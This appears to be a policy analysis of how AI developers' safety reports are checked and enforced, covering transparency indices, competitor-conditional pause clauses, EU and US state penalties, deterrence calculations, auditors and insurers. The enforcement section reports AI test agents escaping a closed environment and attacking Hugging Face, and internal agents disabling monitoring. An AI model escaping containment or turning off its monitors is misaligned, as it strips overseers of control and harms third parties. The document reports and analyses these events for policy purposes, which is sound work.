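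The index does not measure whether a company's reports are true. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the reports and has to assume they are true. It also acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. A company that published many detailed but false results could score well for sharing information.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same limit, because it measures only how much companies disclose. The 2025 edition asked 100 questions about each company's main model, including its training data, computing power and effects. The 13 companies averaged just over 40 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed many of the questions and some of the companies, so the fall does not reliably measure how much secrecy increased.

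If a regulator rewarded high scores on either index, companies would have a reason to publish more pages but little extra reason to test their models harder, because a better test can only reveal more problems.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Some developers' safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Anthropic once committed to pausing development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened earlier commitments to pause. One of the institute's reviewers complained that the developers no longer had to apply their rules strictly if competitors did not.

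Two firms with such clauses resemble the two travelers, except that they choose real safeguards instead of numbers on a form. Suppose both start with strict safeguards, and each step down leaves both firms one unit worse off because accidents become more likely. If the firm that moves first gains two units by releasing its product earlier, it gains overall. Its rival then invokes its own clause and follows. They can repeat this until neither has meaningful safeguards, although both preferred where they started. If moving first is worth only half a unit, neither firm takes the first step.

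These clauses are defensible. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival without making the public any safer. The clauses could even discourage a rival from relaxing its safeguards, because it would expect others to follow soon and remove its advantage. Conditional cooperation works the same way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

That defence depends on each firm knowing what the other has done. A firm that secretly relaxes its safeguards while reporting that they are intact keeps its advantage for longer, because its rival sees no reason to respond. The clauses therefore give firms another motive to overstate safety. A firm that wants to relax its own safeguards may also be too ready to believe that its rival has already done so. An outside check on whether a competitor has relaxed its safeguards would reduce both problems.

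### What the statutes require and punish

A false score can break a law in Europe and in some American states. The penalties vary widely.

| Law | False information covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request from a notified body or national authority | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
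| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The same kinds of answer from the provider of a general-purpose model to the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about following the firm's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | False statements by large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

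Article 101 of the EU AI Act is the most important European provision for safety and capability scores because it covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to impose fines under the article in August 2026, and must show that a provider acted intentionally or negligently. The rule on misleading information applies only to answers the Commission has requested, but a provider that neglects its duties to test and document a model can face the same maximum fine.

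California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer has a defence if it made a statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This rightly protects honest error, but it also makes weak elicitation hard to punish. For example, a developer that gave its model only one attempt per problem could reply that this was normal practice.

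The law deliberately leaves much of the work of managing and reporting risk to developers. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government the power to check it. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules and argue that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The state also has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks must be. If it accepts vague ones, it will have trouble proving that a company broke them.

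SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which should make false statements easier to discover.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators have begun to investigate AI developers, mostly over safety failures and what the companies told the public about their precautions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The office was also monitoring whether AI companies in general were complying with California law.

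California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant monitoring but broke its own policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company then refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

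According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack.

The case concerns descriptions of safeguards and does not allege that OpenAI invented a test score. Such descriptions are harder to check than a number but can mislead a regulator in the same way. The state's claims are still allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still become relevant.

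As part of the state's evidence, the attorney general cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. If disclosures like this mainly lead to lawsuits, other developers may disclose less. A smaller penalty for companies that promptly report their own failures, as Kaplow and Shavell propose, would reduce that risk without excusing the failures.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating the industry. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that the agency confirmed its investigation on 30 September but had not said whether it had found any violations. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and an unnamed source told Axios that the agency wanted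 documents on incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials. Investigators could use these to compare what a company knew with what it told its customers.

The Midas Project's allegation about OpenAI's missing risk assessments would be easier to test than a claim about poor elicitation, because anyone can check whether a document exists.

### Would California's maximum fine deter a false report?

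To deter a single false statement, the expected fine (the penalty multiplied by the chance that the state detects and proves the falsehood) must exceed what the firm gains from the statement.

Suppose a large developer knowingly reports a false risk assessment, which lets it release a model one month earlier and adds $20 million to its profits. Suppose also that the state has a 10% chance of detecting and proving the falsehood. These figures are assumptions, not estimates from any real case. SB 53 counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the $20 million gain is at most about half a month's revenue.

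The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $100,000, or 0.5% of the firm's $20 million gain. The fine would have to be $200 million to deter the firm. Even if detection were certain, the firm would still keep $19 million. The state could seek more by treating each false statement as a separate violation, but at a 10% chance of detection it would need 200 violations to deter the firm.

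A court could also make the firm give up its profits, as California is asking in its suit against OpenAI. With the same 10% chance of detection, the firm would then expect to lose $2.1 million, still far below $20 million. Taking back the profit cannot by itself deter a firm that usually gets away with the offence.

Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from outside the statute. If exposure would also cost the firm $179 million or more in lawsuits, lost customers and lost investment, the firm would do better to report honestly. A large developer could plausibly lose that much, but a small fine might not draw enough attention to cause that loss.

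The European maximum differs because it grows with the firm's turnover. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and gains €20 million from misleading the Commission. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €600 million, so a 10% chance of paying it costs the firm €60 million on average. Any chance above about 3.3% would make the expected fine larger than the gain. For a developer with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum falls to €30 million, and a 10% chance of paying it costs €3 million on average, less than the €20 million gain. These calculations also assume that the Commission imposes the maximum, which it may rarely do.

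Raising the chance of detection may be easier than raising the fine, and employees can help detect false reports. A worker who has seen the internal results can reveal weak elicitation that the final report would not show. SB 53 protects some workers who report serious dangers. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and that some companies' policies covered misleading statements to regulators.

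### Outside auditors

The main argument for auditors is that they can examine evidence that a company cannot safely publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them access to models, training records and staff, under rules that protect trade secrets. The auditors would check the company's claims and examine how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm inside a company before any customer uses it. They would choose their own measures instead of only repeating the company's tests, which could expose weak elicitation.

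Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for advanced developers in general. For the leading developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, with more access for auditors and less reliance on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues consider both that level and the third infeasible for now.

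A first-level audit could therefore catch careless errors but miss deliberate deception. In the audit model, the chance of detection would be highest for the least serious cases. The audit could even make matters worse if customers and regulators took it as proof that the developer's scores were true.

The results also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change its model or the software around it within days. Brundage and colleagues want an audit to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. That would require continuous monitoring, which is more expensive and more intrusive than an annual report.

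Some proposals would let government-licensed private organisations compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that these organisations would understand the technology better and could update their standards faster than a government agency. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has created a trial scheme with up to five such organisations. Their certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

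AI Frontiers objects that developers would normally choose and pay their own certifiers. A strict certifier could then lose business to a lenient one, as happened in Gujarat's pollution auditing before its reform. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Gujarat's central fund and random assignment would be an obvious place to start, although random assignment is less useful if only a few organisations have the skills to audit an advanced model.

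### Insurers

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that accepts an inflated safety score may have to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a stronger financial reason to check the score than a certifier paid by the developer. The insurer can reward real improvements by charging safer developers less, and it can refuse to cover developers that won't provide evidence.

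This works best for harms that happen fairly often and lead to clear claims. Insurers have little experience from which to price rare disasters, and they limit what they will pay for them. Suppose a model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing €10 billion of damage. The average loss is €10 million a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most €100 million expects to lose only €100,000. Its premium and its incentive to check the developer's report would therefore reflect only 1% of the average loss. Harms for which no court holds the developer liable would not affect the premium.

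The developer would also have a new reason to misreport, because a better safety score would lower its premium. Chen's analysis of insurance for AI agents showed that the contract works only if the insurer has a realistic chance of detecting each profitable lie. An insurer could hire its own auditors to detect these lies, and the developer would then no longer control who audits it.

Insurers may not want to sell cover on these terms. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have asked governments to decide whether they can exclude AI risks from their policies. If governments allow broad exclusions, a developer may be unable to buy the cover the law requires. If governments forbid them, insurers may charge every developer a high price until they have enough evidence to identify the safer ones.
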